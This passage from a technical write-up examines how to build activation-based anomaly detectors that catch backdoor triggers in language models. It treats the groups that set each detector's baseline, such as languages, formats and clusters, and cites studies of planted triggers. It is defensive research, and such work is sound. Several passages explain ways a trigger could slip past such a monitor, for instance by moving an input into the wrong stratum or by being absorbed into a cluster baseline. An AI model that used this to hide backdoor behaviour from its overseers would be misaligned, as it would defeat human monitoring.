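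The most obvious alternative to a full covariance is to use fewer axes. On image classifiers, *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) kept enough principal axes to cover 99.5% of the variance, which removed up to 90% of the dimensions. But the discarded 0.5% of the variance may contain the evidence of an anomaly. Kamoi and Kobayashi's image detector relied mostly on low-variance axes. The same seems to hold for triggers in language models, since *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) found the clearest anomalies in dimensions where clean prompts vary little.

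A diagonal covariance keeps all the dimensions but ignores the correlations between them. The score is then a sum over coordinates:

D² = (x₁ − μ₁)²/σ₁² + … + (x_d − μ_d)²/σ_d²

Here σⱼ² is the variance of coordinate j. A diagonal covariance takes few samples to estimate, but harmless scores vary more when coordinates are correlated. If the typical correlation between two coordinates is only 0.1, the standard deviation of the score rises from 91 to about 590. The threshold then has to rise too, and weak triggers score below it. A diagonal covariance also can't detect a trigger that leaves each coordinate within its usual range but changes the usual relationship between them.

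### Shrinkage towards the identity

Shrinkage keeps the correlations but pulls the noisy estimate towards something simpler. The usual target is a matrix with the same variance in every direction:

Σ̂ = (1 − α)C + αvI

C is the covariance estimated from the sample, v is its average variance, I is the identity matrix and α is a number between 0 and 1. Any α above zero makes the zero variances positive, so the inverse exists even with only a few samples.

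Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage uses the same formula but calculates α from the data, so the auditor has nothing to tune. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020), which applies the method to image anomalies, explains that it chooses the α that minimises the expected squared error of the covariance. This criterion doesn't quite suit anomaly detection, because the largest variances dominate the squared error, while D² is most sensitive to the smallest ones.

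This mismatch is worse for activations because their variance differs so much between axes. Suppose the average variance is 1 and one axis has a variance of 0.01. With α = 0.1, the shrunken variance on that axis is 0.109, about eleven times too high, so a trigger along that axis adds only about an eleventh of what it should.

*Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (Talur, Smirnov and Missault, copyright 2023, posted online in 2026) contains the best test of shrinkage on text. It used a tied detector to recognise chatbot requests that matched none of the known intents, such as setting an alarm or checking the weather. The detector ran on 768-dimensional activations from RoBERTa, a fill-in-the-blank model.

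Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, achieved an AUROC of 0.998 on the ROSTD dataset with this kind of detector and about 30,000 training requests. Talur and colleagues later trained the model on only five examples of each of the 12 intents. The AUROC was 0.850 when they also estimated the covariance from those 60 examples, and 0.989 when they kept the same model but estimated the covariance from all 30,000. Most of the drop from 0.998 to 0.850 therefore came from estimating the covariance from too few examples, not from the poorly trained model.

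Most of the improvement in AUROC had come by about 400 samples, even though the covariance matrix had 768 dimensions and so still had no inverse. AUROC compares new harmless inputs with new anomalous ones, and a bad covariance estimate inflates the scores of both relative to the fitting data. A detector can therefore rank inputs well at 400 samples and still have a useless threshold if the auditor set it on the fitting data.

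With only five examples per intent, simple corrections recovered much of the loss. The table shows the AUROC on each dataset, with α = 0.1 for the fixed shrinkage.

| Dataset | Samples for the covariance | Uncorrected | Diagonal | Fixed shrinkage | Ledoit–Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 broad intents | 15 | 0.714 | 0.948 | 0.949 | 0.949 |
| SNIPS, 5 intents | 25 | 0.766 | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
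| ROSTD, 12 intents | 60 | 0.851 | 0.939 | 0.944 | 0.943 |
| CLINC150, 150 intents | 750 | 0.943 | 0.944 | 0.948 | 0.948 |

The choice of correction made little difference. On ROSTD with 12 intents, shrinkage recovered about two thirds of the gap between 60 samples and 30,000. On CLINC150 it barely helped, and with ten examples per intent (1,500 samples in all) it didn't help at all.

Talur and colleagues also found a problem with adding classes that is unrelated to noise. Going from 3 known intents to 20 cut the distance between an unknown request and the nearest class mean by 20%, because with more means, one is more likely to be close by. A detector that scores each input against its nearest stratum would have the same problem as the auditor added languages and domains. Identifying the stratum from the text instead would avoid it.

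### Borrowing a covariance from the other strata

The identity matrix is a poor guess at the covariance of Swahili activations. The average covariance of the other strata is probably a much better one, so the auditor can shrink towards that first:

Ĉₛ = (1 − β)Cₛ + βW

Cₛ is the covariance estimated from stratum s alone, and W is the shared within-stratum covariance. Setting β = 1 gives the tied detector, and β = 0 gives the per-stratum one. If there are too few samples overall to invert W, the auditor can also shrink Ĉₛ towards the identity, using the earlier formula. *Linear shrinkage of sample covariance matrix or matrices under elliptical distributions* (2023) reviews this two-step method, which statisticians developed for classification.

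Raninen and Ollila (2020) proved in *Coupled regularized sample covariance matrix estimator for multiple classes* that some shrinkage towards the average always reduces the expected squared error, however different the classes are. The best amount of shrinkage, β, may be tiny.

Full pooling is riskier. In their simulations with 200 dimensions and four classes, it helped when the classes had similar covariances, all fairly close to the identity. A class with 25 samples then had a relative squared error of 11.5 using its own covariance, 1.25 using the shared one and 0.09 using both kinds of shrinkage. But when they drew the covariance structures and sample sizes at random, the shared covariance had about twice the total error of separate ones. Using both kinds of shrinkage still gave less than a tenth of the error of separate covariances.

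Even a moderate weight on a stratum's own covariance estimate can substantially inflate scores at d = 4,096. Suppose the auditor has 1,000 Swahili prompts, and Swahili's true covariance equals W. With 10% of the weight on Swahili's own estimate, a new harmless prompt scores about 4,230 on average instead of 4,096. With 50%, it scores about 6,660. The estimate is invertible in both cases, so the auditor gets no warning that the scores are wrong.

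β is hard to choose because the auditor has no triggered inputs on which to compare detection rates. Raninen and Ollila calculate the weights that minimise the squared error, assuming that the data follow one of a broad family of bell-shaped distributions. Their method shares Ledoit–Wolf's bias towards high-variance axes. The auditor could instead choose the β that gives held-out harmless prompts the highest probability under the fitted Gaussian, which heavily penalises underestimated variances.

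A single average may also be the wrong target, because Spanish text is probably more useful than Python code for estimating the covariance of Portuguese activations. *Linear pooling of sample covariance matrices* (2020) gives each class its own weighted sum of all the classes' covariances, plus a multiple of the identity. In Raninen and Ollila's simulations, this did slightly better than their own method when the classes had different structures, and about equally well when they were similar. For a few dozen languages, the extra weights are easy to estimate because there is only one for each pair.

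### Letting the data decide how much to share

The amount of sharing should depend on the size of the stratum, and a hierarchical prior makes this happen automatically. It treats the covariances of the strata as random draws centred on W, and the data determine how widely the draws spread. In the standard version, which uses an inverse-Wishart distribution, the estimate for a stratum with n samples is approximately

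Σ̂ₛ = (mW + nCₛ)/(m + n)

The prior counts as m imaginary samples whose covariance is W. If m is 900, W gets 90% of the weight in the estimate for a stratum with 100 prompts, and about 9% for a stratum with 9,000. The fitted m is small if the covariances of the strata differ a lot, which makes the estimates nearly independent. If they barely differ, m is large and the result is close to the tied detector.

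Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, tested this on image models. To check whether it was needed, they first measured how much the covariances of the 1,000 ImageNet classes differed on the top 128 principal axes. The differences were systematically larger than sampling noise alone would produce, so the tied detector's assumption that all classes have the same covariance was false.

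On ImageNet, with anomalies that resembled the normal images, the tied covariance still had an AUROC of 0.793, compared with 0.707 for a separate full covariance for each class, even with the hierarchical prior. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, separate covariances did slightly better, with 0.906 compared with 0.898 for the tied one.

The amount of data per class explains much of this. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and the model had 512 dimensions, which gives almost ten images per dimension. ImageNet has about 1,300 images per class for 768 dimensions, or fewer than two per dimension. Without a prior, new normal images would score about 11% too high on CIFAR-10 and about two and a half times as high as they should on ImageNet. The prior reduced this error but didn't eliminate it. When Linderman and colleagues varied the number of dimensions on ImageNet, performance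 with separate full covariances stopped improving at around 128 dimensions, and they concluded that the model was overfitting.

They also suspect the prior, which uses a single number, m, to set the strength of sharing in all directions, although classes might differ greatly along some axes and hardly at all along others. The ratio of samples to dimensions can't be the whole explanation, because on CIFAR-100, with about one image per dimension in each class, separate covariances lost by only 0.01. The number of classes may matter too, because with 1,000 badly estimated covariances, an anomalous image has many chances to fit one by accident.

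Linderman and colleagues' "coupled diagonal" model was the best detector on the difficult ImageNet anomalies, at 0.810. They had noticed that a class with above-average variance on one axis tended to have above-average variance on nearly all of them. Their model gives each class one overall scale and lets the variance on each axis depart somewhat from it, ignoring correlations.

Ignoring correlations was acceptable because the features had first been whitened and rotated so that the average within-class covariance was diagonal. On the raw features, the same model scored 0.795, barely above the tied detector. On anomalies that looked very different from the normal images, the tied detector scored higher than the coupled model (0.927 to 0.907), and on CIFAR-10 the coupled model was worse than both alternatives.

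### From image classes to languages

The sample-size formula also applies to language models, because it depends only on n and d. At d = 4,096, matching ImageNet's ratio of images to dimensions would take about 7,000 prompts per language, and matching CIFAR-10's would take about 40,000. An auditor might find 40,000 prompts in English, Chinese or Python, but probably not in Swahili.

The AUROC figures carry over less well, because languages may be less tightly clustered than image or intent classes. ImageNet classes are also roughly equal in size, so W represents all of them about equally. In a reference set that is 90% English, W would mostly reflect English, so shrinking the Swahili estimate towards it could do more harm than these experiments suggest. Weighting the strata equally would reduce English's influence but add noise from the smallest strata.

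The single overall scale looks like the most promising idea to transfer. Some languages seem to be more loosely clustered than others, and estimating how loosely takes very little data because all the dimensions contribute. If the activations are Gaussian, 100 prompts at d = 4,096 determine the scale to within about 0.2%, though strong correlations left after whitening would make the estimate less precise. Nobody seems to have tested the idea on language strata.

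Min and colleagues provide direct evidence that a few hundred prompts can be enough to fit a diagonal detector on a large language model. They used 200 clean prompts to fit detectors for four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, each fine-tuned with hidden behaviours. They computed a diagonal Mahalanobis score for the change in activation from each layer to the next at the last prompt token. They then combined the 28 to 48 layer scores using a covariance with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which is much easier to estimate than a covariance in 4,096 dimensions. On average, the detectors missed between 0.7% and 4.2% of triggered inputs, depending on the model. These averages exclude two fine-tuned models in which triggered and clean prompts looked nearly the same.

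The 200 prompts have to come from the domain being monitored. A general set of instructions didn't work as a baseline for questions about emails or code. With only 80 prompts from the same domain, the detector caught every text instruction an attacker had planted in the material, at false-positive rates of 13% to 19%.

Those rates exceed the 10% target, as do the averages of 12.5% to 15.7% in the tests on hidden behaviours. Min and colleagues attribute this to random variation with 200 samples, but random variation should leave some models below the target, and all four were above it.

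The way they set the threshold may be part of the cause. They scored each of the 200 prompts after removing it from the data and refitting, which is sensible with so few prompts. But they describe refitting only the final covariance of layer scores, so the means and variances of the individual coordinates still included the held-out prompt. If the coordinates were Gaussian and uncorrelated, each layer's squared score would average 4,076 for prompts included in that earlier fit and 4,158 for new ones, a difference of nearly one standard deviation. An auditor with a small stratum should therefore repeat the whole fit, including the means, for each held-out prompt.

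## How are the groups chosen, and how is an input matched to one?

The calculations so far apply when the auditor already knows each input's stratum. In practice, someone has to define the strata and choose a procedure for matching each new input to one. A poor choice at either step can hide a trigger even if every mean and covariance is exact.

### Context and behaviour

*Conditional Anomaly Detection* (Song, Wu et al., 2007) divides each data point's attributes into environmental ones, which set the context, and indicator ones, which can reveal an anomaly. The aim is to flag fewer unremarkable data points. The method fits a mixture of Gaussians to each set of attributes and learns which components of one usually accompany which components of the other. A data point is anomalous if its indicator attributes are unusual for its environment, but not merely because the environment itself is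 unusual.

The same attribute can be the context for one detector and the thing another detector tests. *Wisdom of the Contexts* (Calikus, Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a heating system. High heat consumption is normal in winter and suspicious in summer, so one detector tests heat consumption with temperature as the context. A broken valve shows up as too much hot water flowing for the heat consumed, so another detector tests the flow with heat consumption as the context. Catching both faults takes both detectors.

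In activation anomaly detection, the context c is the stratum and the tested attribute is the activation x. *Out of Context* (2026) expresses the difference as

p(x) = ∫ p(x | c) p(c) dc

A pooled baseline approximates p(x), which is low for Swahili prompts simply because p(Swahili) is low. A baseline fitted only to Swahili prompts instead approximates p(x | Swahili), which doesn't depend on how common Swahili is.

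Strata should be defined only by attributes that the trigger doesn't change and that are not themselves the trigger. If the trigger changes an input's stratum, the auditor compares the input with the wrong group, which may be the group that the hidden behaviour resembles. If the stratum is itself the trigger, for example because the model misbehaves on all Swahili text, every Swahili prompt in the reference set contains the trigger and the hidden behaviour becomes part of the Swahili baseline.

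An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can judge how easily a given attribute might break the rule, but can't check whether it does.

### Which attributes can set the context?

Grouping by language is fairly safe if the auditor identifies the language from the whole text, because a long English prompt is still English after a short trigger phrase is added, even one in another language. The remaining risk is that the language itself is the trigger.

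Grouping by topic is riskier. Adding two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, one of the triggers that Haselhorst and colleagues examined, could move a short question about cooking into a stratum for literature. Topics also have no natural boundaries, so an auditor who keeps subdividing them may end up with a stratum that contains little except the trigger. A broad stratum such as fiction is therefore safer than a narrow one such as Harry Potter.

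File format is hard to change by accident. For example, adding a phrase to a comment in a Python file doesn't make it a JSON file. But an attacker could still choose a rare format as the trigger.

Grouping inputs by prompt length works if the bands are wide. If each band covers 200 tokens and lengths are spread evenly within it, adding a five-token phrase moves only one prompt in forty into the next band.

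When grouping inputs by chat template, the text that software wraps around a user's message, the auditor should define the stratum by the template's fixed wording and ignore what fills its slots. The template seems the safest feature to group by because the operator controls it, but its slots can hold things such as the date or a deployment tag, and both have served as triggers.

### Labels from metadata and text

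Metadata is the best basis for the groups when it exists. Reading a file extension or the name of the application that sent the prompt takes almost no computation, and the wording of the prompt doesn't change either one.

To match an input to a language group, the auditor will usually need an automatic language identifier, and existing ones are fast enough. *CommonLID* (2026) found that OpenLID-v2 labelled texts at a rate of a million per 76 seconds, while GlotLID, which covers 1,868 languages, took a little over five minutes per million.

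The accuracy of language identifiers is a bigger problem, especially for the languages that most need their own baseline. *DIVERS-Bench* (2025) measured it by F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of a language's texts that an identifier finds with the share of texts it assigns to that language that really belong there. F1 was consistently above 85 for languages with plenty of data and often below 30 for those with little.

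Errors on common languages also contaminate the baselines for rare ones. Suppose a reference set has 9,000 English prompts and 100 Swahili ones, and the identifier labels 0.5% of the English prompts as Swahili. Even if it recognises all the Swahili prompts, 45 of the 145 prompts in the Swahili stratum are English, which pulls the stratum's mean almost a third of the way towards the English mean. *OpenLID-v3* (2026) warns of this kind of contamination in multilingual datasets. When building the reference set, an auditor can reduce it by using text whose language is known from its source, or by keeping only prompts on which two identifiers agree.

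Ready-made classifiers exist for topics and domains too, but each uses its own fixed categories, which may not suit the auditor's prompts. The auditor could instead run the prompts through a separate text encoder, a model that turns each text into a vector, and cluster the vectors. If the encoder comes from a different developer, the attacker could not have trained the hidden behaviour into it, so it treats the trigger as ordinary text. The Shakespeare problem remains, because an encoder also responds to the trigger phrase's topic.

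### Clusters in the audited model's own activations

The auditor can cluster the activations that the detector already uses, which requires no labels or second model. These activations reflect the differences that cause false alarms. But they also reflect the hidden behaviour, so the auditor can break the rule most easily with this source.

Clustering activations is an established way to find triggered inputs. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) applied it to classifiers trained on data that an attacker had tampered with. One classifier rated movie reviews as positive or negative, and the attacker had added a signature to some positive reviews and labelled them negative. The researchers took the last hidden layer's activations for each class, reduced their dimensions and split them into two clusters with k-means,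 which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres. More than 99% of the time, the tampered examples fell into a different cluster from the legitimate ones.

Chen and colleagues treated an unusually small cluster as a sign of an attack. If an auditor instead turns every cluster into a stratum, and the reference set contains enough triggered inputs, those inputs get their own mean and covariance, and later triggered inputs score as normal. Cluster size doesn't help distinguish an attack from a rare language, which also forms a small cluster. The auditor would have to read a sample of prompts from each cluster before accepting it as a stratum.

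Large language models can show the same separation. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) planted the trigger "Current year: 2024" in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found that triggered inputs formed outlying clusters in the final layer, though the pattern in the middle layers was harder to interpret. The evidence comes from two-dimensional plots made with t-SNE, which can exaggerate gaps between groups. However, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that triggered and clean images overlap when the trigger is subtle, such as one changed pixel.

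A trigger can change which cluster an input joins even if the reference set is clean and so has no cluster for the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) followed harmful prompts through a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat with a planted trigger. Prompts with the trigger resembled other harmful prompts at layer 1 but had moved towards harmless ones by layers 11 and 21. A detector that matched them to the nearest cluster at those later layers might therefore compare them with harmless prompts.

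Identifying an input's language from its activations carries a similar risk. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* studied models in which three Latin words switch the output from English to French or German. It ranked the attention heads, which move information between token positions, once by how much they contributed to the trigger's effect and once by how much they contributed to the natural output language. Three to six heads were in the top ten of both rankings, depending on the model and language. An activation-based identifier could therefore label a triggered English prompt as French, at least at some layers, and give it the French baseline, while a text-based identifier would still label it as English.

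### A test of clustering on source code

In *Deep Learning-Based Out-of-distribution Source Code Data Identification*, Nguyen, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used clusters, each with its own covariance, to recognise unfamiliar security flaws in C and C++ functions. They trained a network on functions from one to three categories of flaw, such as incorrect authorisation, and used vulnerable functions from another category as the anomalies. The network learned to select the statements that best predicted whether a function was vulnerable. During training, k-means grouped the vulnerable functions, and the network learned to move members of the same group closer together and different groups further apart.

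One study divided the training representations into K clusters, with K chosen from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and gave each cluster its own mean and covariance. It scored each new function by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster, and set the threshold to flag 5% of held-out normal functions.

At that threshold, the detector caught between 23% and 67% of the anomalies across ten combinations of categories, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.90. SSD, a detector that also uses Mahalanobis distance but trains the network without the clusters, caught 14% to 53% and did worse in every combination.

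These results provide little evidence about whether separate covariances help, because much of the advantage came from how Nguyen and colleagues trained the network. When they removed the cluster-based training and one other training step, AUROC fell by 0.135 on average. An auditor who receives a finished model can't reshape its activations this way.

In *Task Agnostic and Post-hoc Unseen Distribution Detection*, Dua, Yang and colleagues (2022) came closer to the auditor's position by clustering the features of finished image models. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians rather than using k-means, which tends to find round clusters and, in their tests, missed anomalies close to a cluster. On bone X-rays with altered brightness, eight clusters gave an average AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.821 for a tied detector that used the true classes. Some cluster counts worked badly on artificial data,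 so they also combined the scores from several counts. Averaging those scores gave 0.820 on the X-rays.

### Three matching rules

The auditor can match a new input x to the strata in three ways. D²ₛ(x) is the squared distance from x to stratum s, computed with that stratum's mean and covariance.

- Assignment: choose a stratum ŝ from the text or metadata, and use D²_ŝ(x).
- Smallest distance: use the minimum of D²ₛ(x) over all strata.
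- Probability weighting: use −2 log Σₛ pₛ N(x; μₛ, Σₛ), where pₛ is the stratum's share, N is the Gaussian density and the first Σ is a sum over strata.

The smallest-distance rule needs no label for the new input. If the detector compares each distance with its own stratum's threshold, adding strata can't raise the false-positive rate in any of them. Keevers (2020) proved this in *Uniform Calibration of Anomaly Detectors with Multiple Sub-Classes for Robust Performance* for any set of detectors that raises an alarm only when every one of them flags the input. The rule is less sensitive, though, because it misses a triggered input that looks normal for even one stratum.

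Keevers used handwritten digits to measure how often anomalies are missed when every detector must flag an input. Each digit had its own neural-network detector, set to flag about 20% of normal examples. To simulate a new kind of anomaly, he removed one digit's detector and checked how often the other nine all flagged that digit. Individual detectors flagged between 45% and 100% of 9s, but only 29% of 9s were flagged by every detector. For 1s, the figure was 1%.

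The accepted region grows as strata are added. An input shifted by r standard deviations from a stratum's mean scores r² higher on average. With d = 4,096, the Gaussian threshold is 213 above the average score, so the input is more likely to pass than not if r is below about 14.6. Suppose the language means are scattered at random over a square 100 standard deviations wide, on two axes along which languages differ. Each stratum then covers about 7% of the square. If a trigger moves an input to a random point in the square, the chance of landing where the input will probably pass is about 7% with one stratum, 29% with five, 50% with ten and 87% with thirty. If each input is instead assigned to one stratum, the chance stays at 7%.

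In a space with more dimensions, the groups would fill the space more slowly. But a trigger that makes a model switch languages may push activations straight towards another language's mean rather than in a random direction. Talur and colleagues found that extra intents bring unknown requests closer to a known one, which is a milder case of the same problem.

The smallest-distance rule can also choose the wrong baseline when the covariances differ. Suppose Swahili activations have 20% more variance than English ones in every direction, and the means are 10 English standard deviations apart. An English prompt scores 4,096 on average against the English baseline and (4,096 + 100)/1.2 ≈ 3,497 against the Swahili one, so the rule matches English prompts to the Swahili baseline. At a threshold of 4,309, a trigger acting in an unrelated direction would then have to move an English prompt by about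 31 standard deviations to have an even chance of detection, compared with 15 under the English baseline. Even if Swahili had only 5% more variance, practically every English prompt would match the wrong baseline.

Probability weighting corrects the match. When one stratum dominates the sum, as it nearly always does in thousands of dimensions, the score is, apart from a constant,

D²ₛ(x) + log |Σₛ| − 2 log pₛ

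The determinant |Σₛ| grows with the stratum's spread. In the example it adds 747 to the Swahili score, so English prompts match English again. But real Swahili prompts now have an average score of 4,843, and a threshold that flags 1% of English prompts flags nearly all Swahili ones. The density of a loose cluster is low even at its centre, so a density threshold brings back the false alarms that separate baselines are meant to remove.

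The share pₛ has the same effect on a smaller scale. Keevers points out that on a single axis, a density threshold that flags 5% of normal data can flag nearly everything in a separate group that makes up 3% of the data. At d = 4,096 the share matters much less, because lowering it from 90% to 1% adds only 9 points.

An auditor who must match by activations should therefore use the density to choose the stratum and the distance to score the input. Assigning the stratum from the text is still safer, because a trigger can't then change the stratum just by changing the activations. If the language identifier gives two or three plausible languages, the auditor can use the smallest distance among them. With two candidates, the accepted share of the square is about 13%, compared with 87% for all thirty.

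### Mixed and unfamiliar inputs

Assignment works badly when a text belongs to more than one stratum. *DIVERS-Bench* found that on mixed-language text, language identifiers often detect one language and miss the other, and strongly favour dominant languages such as English. Suppose the English and Swahili means are 30 standard deviations apart. If a mixed prompt is matched to the English baseline but its activation lies near the Swahili mean, it scores about 900 too high, and a false alarm is almost certain. If the activation lies halfway between the means, it scores 225 too high against either baseline, so neither baseline fits.

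For common mixtures, the auditor can create a stratum with its own mean and the shared covariance, which takes only about a hundred prompts. For rarer ones, they could estimate the share of words in each language and use only the corresponding point on the line between the two languages' means as the baseline. However, identifying the language of single words is difficult. *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming* (2026) trained an identifier for 125 Latin-script languages on isolated words as well as sentences. On segments of 6 to 10 characters, its F1 was 14 points higher than GlotLID's.

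Code with non-English comments contains both a programming language and a human language. A Python file with Swahili comments may be unusual in a group for Python, where most comments are in English, and in a group for Swahili, which is mostly prose. Nguyen and colleagues deleted comments and non-ASCII characters before training, so their study can't show how much this matters.

Making a stratum for every combination leaves few prompts in each. Thirty languages and ten formats give 300 combinations, or an average of about 33 prompts each in a reference set of 10,000. The auditor could instead predict each combination's mean by adding a language offset and a format offset to the overall mean, which requires estimating only about 40 offsets. Calikus and colleagues describe a related method for sparse contexts, ROCOD, which combines the average of the few similar cases with a prediction from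 a regression on all the data. The additive prediction will be wrong if, say, Swahili comments affect activations differently from Swahili prose, so the auditor should check it on combinations with enough prompts.

A language identifier can only assign labels for the languages it covers, so it mislabels text in any other language and the auditor uses the wrong baseline. *CommonLID* lists identifiers that cover as few as 99 languages. The auditor should choose an identifier that covers far more languages than there are baselines, so that it can recognise languages that have no baseline.

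When a prompt is in a language with no baseline, it is more honest to record that than to score the prompt against another baseline. *Unsupervised Contextual Anomaly Detection using Joint Deep Variational Generative Models* (2019) points out that when the context itself is new, there is no information about what normal behaviour in it looks like. The nearest stratum's baseline would give a number with no clear meaning, and the pooled baseline would probably raise an alarm whether or not the prompt contained a trigger. These prompts should be counted separately from alarms and passes, and a sample should be sent for review. Once reviewers have collected about a hundred harmless prompts in the language, it can have its own mean with the shared covariance.

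The auditor must use a prompt's text or metadata to decide whether it has a baseline. If the auditor also exempted prompts whose activations were far from every group, the detector would skip the inputs it is supposed to catch.

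## Can a nearest-neighbour search over a diverse corpus replace separate groups?

A nearest-neighbour detector compares each input only with the stored examples most like it, so it needs no labels and the auditor doesn't have to define groups or match inputs to them. It would compare a Swahili prompt with other Swahili prompts, as long as the corpus contained some. But harmless text in rare languages still gets too high an anomaly score unless the auditor corrects for how thinly the corpus covers each language.

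### How the detector works

The auditor runs the reference set through the model and stores every activation, instead of summarising them as a mean and covariance. The score of a new activation x is its distance to the k-th closest stored activation, x₍ₖ₎:

r_k(x) = ‖x − x₍ₖ₎‖

With k = 1, one odd reference prompt can make everything near it look normal. A larger k makes this less likely.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) tested nearest-neighbour detection on image classifiers, after dividing each activation vector by its length. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets the threshold at a chosen percentile of the distances from each reference point to its own k-th nearest neighbour.

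Nearest-neighbour search doesn't assume that normal activations form a Gaussian cloud or any other shape. In the two-language example, a point halfway between the languages had a pooled Mahalanobis score of zero. A nearest-neighbour detector would give it a high score because no reference prompt is near it.

Sun and colleagues found that their image features failed a test for multivariate normality. On ImageNet, using a classifier trained in the standard way, their nearest-neighbour detector had an average AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.55 for a Mahalanobis detector. Some of that advantage may come from dividing each feature vector by its length. In another ImageNet model, this step reduced the share of anomalous images misclassified as normal by 61 percentage points. Müller and Hein later found that it also improves Mahalanobis detectors.

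### Why rare languages still set it off

Wilkinghoff and Tan (2026), in *Can We Predict kNN-Based Anomalous Sound Detection Performance from Embedding-Space Geometry?*, give a formula for the distance to the k-th neighbour. Leaving out random variation, it is

r_k(x) ≈ (k / (nρV))^(1/m)

Here n is the size of the reference set, ρ is the density of normal data around x, m is the number of directions in which the data vary locally, and V is the volume of an m-dimensional ball of radius 1. The nearest neighbours are further away where the density is low.

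Suppose the corpus has 9,900 English prompts and 100 Swahili ones, and each language's activations are spread evenly over a region of the same size. With k = 1, the auditor flags a prompt if its nearest reference is farther than a threshold distance, set to flag 1% of harmless English prompts. An English prompt then has 4.6 references within that distance on average, since the chance of having none is 1%. A Swahili prompt has 0.05 on average, so about 95% of harmless Swahili prompts are flagged.

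A corpus ten times larger with the same mix of languages would give the same result, because the threshold would shrink along with the distances. In a diverse corpus, a Swahili prompt has Swahili neighbours, but they may be farther away than an English prompt's neighbours.

The imbalance does less damage if the activations are Gaussian, with 4,096 dimensions and unit variance in every direction, because a prompt's score then depends heavily on its distance from the centre of its own language. The average squared distance to the nearest reference is about 7,600 in English and 7,800 in Swahili. A threshold that flags 1% of English prompts still flags about 40% of Swahili ones.

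### Evening out the corpus

The simplest correction is balanced sampling, which keeps the same number of references from each stratum. In the Gaussian example, cutting English to 100 prompts equalises the false-positive rates but modestly reduces detection, from 94% with the full English set to about 89% for the same trigger.

Sun and colleagues' results also suggest that large reference sets are highly redundant. On ImageNet, a random 1% of the training images gave nearly the same AUROC as all of them (0.906 versus 0.909 for their better model). But ImageNet's classes are roughly equal in size, so each kept about ten images. A random 1% of the corpus in the example would keep about 99 English prompts and one Swahili prompt.

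Balanced sampling requires stratum labels for the reference set, and it can't correct for one language's activations being more spread out than another's. In an idealised case with 100 prompts per language, if Swahili had 5% more variance than English in every direction, a threshold that flagged 1% of English prompts would flag about 90% of Swahili ones. In this case, the 5% difference in variance matters more than a hundredfold difference in sample size.

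The auditor could instead add artificial references for the rare groups. SMOTE, a standard oversampling method, creates them at random points between real examples. In thousands of dimensions, this can overcorrect. A point halfway between two Swahili activations lies closer to the Swahili centre than either of them, because their deviations from it partly cancel out. In the Gaussian example, harmless Swahili prompts would then have an average squared distance of about 5,900, well below the English average. A trigger would have to move a Swahili prompt by more than 40 standard deviations to reach the threshold, compared with about 15 for an English prompt.

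Coreset selection thins the corpus without labels. Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, use it in PatchCore, a detector that finds defects in pictures of manufactured products. From the full set M, they look for the subset C of a given size that minimises

max over m in M of (min over c in C of ‖m − c‖)

The best subset minimises the largest distance from any original point to its nearest retained point. Finding that subset is too slow, so a greedy algorithm approximates it by repeatedly adding the point furthest from those already chosen.

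Random selection can miss a small cluster, whereas greedy coreset selection soon reaches it because the cluster is far from everything else. Roth and colleagues kept 1% of their stored vectors, and AUROC barely changed (99.0% compared with 99.1%), while the time per image fell from 0.6 to 0.17 seconds. However, coreset selection can only thin out crowded regions and can't add references where the corpus has few.

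It also favours anomalies, since they are also far from everything else. Jung, Park and colleagues (2025), in *TailedCore*, tested this on 15 types of product, nine of which had only four reference images each. They also added defective images until these made up 10% of the reference set. PatchCore had an AUROC of 92% on the rare products but only 71% on the common ones, where it had stored defects as normal.

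SoftPatch, which first removes the 15% of image patches that look most like outliers, showed the opposite pattern, scoring 98% on common products and 68% on rare ones. The cleaning step had removed most of the rare products' patches. An auditor who automatically removes outliers from a multilingual corpus could lose most of the Swahili text in the same way.

Jung and colleagues' own detector estimates how many similar images each reference image has, and puts back those that seem to come from small classes. It reached 96% on rare products and 95% on common ones. This depends on defective images still looking enough like their product to be counted in a large class. If a trigger moved activations into a small cluster of their own, the detector would mistake them for a rare language.

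### Correcting for local density

Another approach keeps the whole corpus and judges each distance by how far apart references usually are in that region. The best-known method is the local outlier factor, or LOF:

LOF(x) = average over the K nearest neighbours y of R(x)/R(y)

R(x) is the average distance from x to its K nearest neighbours. If a neighbour is closer to x than to its own K-th nearest neighbour, the average uses the second distance instead. A score near 1 means that x is about as isolated as its neighbours.

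LOF can flag rare groups too rarely or too often. In *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024) simulated two equal groups and then removed up to 80% of one. LOF flagged the thinned group less often, partly because its outliers sat close together and hid one another, and false alarms rose in the other group. Isolation forest, which measures how easily random cuts isolate a point, flagged the thinned group too often. When Ding and colleagues instead split one group into many small clusters, LOF wrongly flagged those clusters.

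The outliers in these simulations were in the comparison data, so they could mask one another. Triggered prompts can't do this if the reference set is clean. The problem with small clusters is more relevant to an auditor. If a language has fewer than K references, some of a prompt's K nearest neighbours must come from other languages, whose references may be much closer together.

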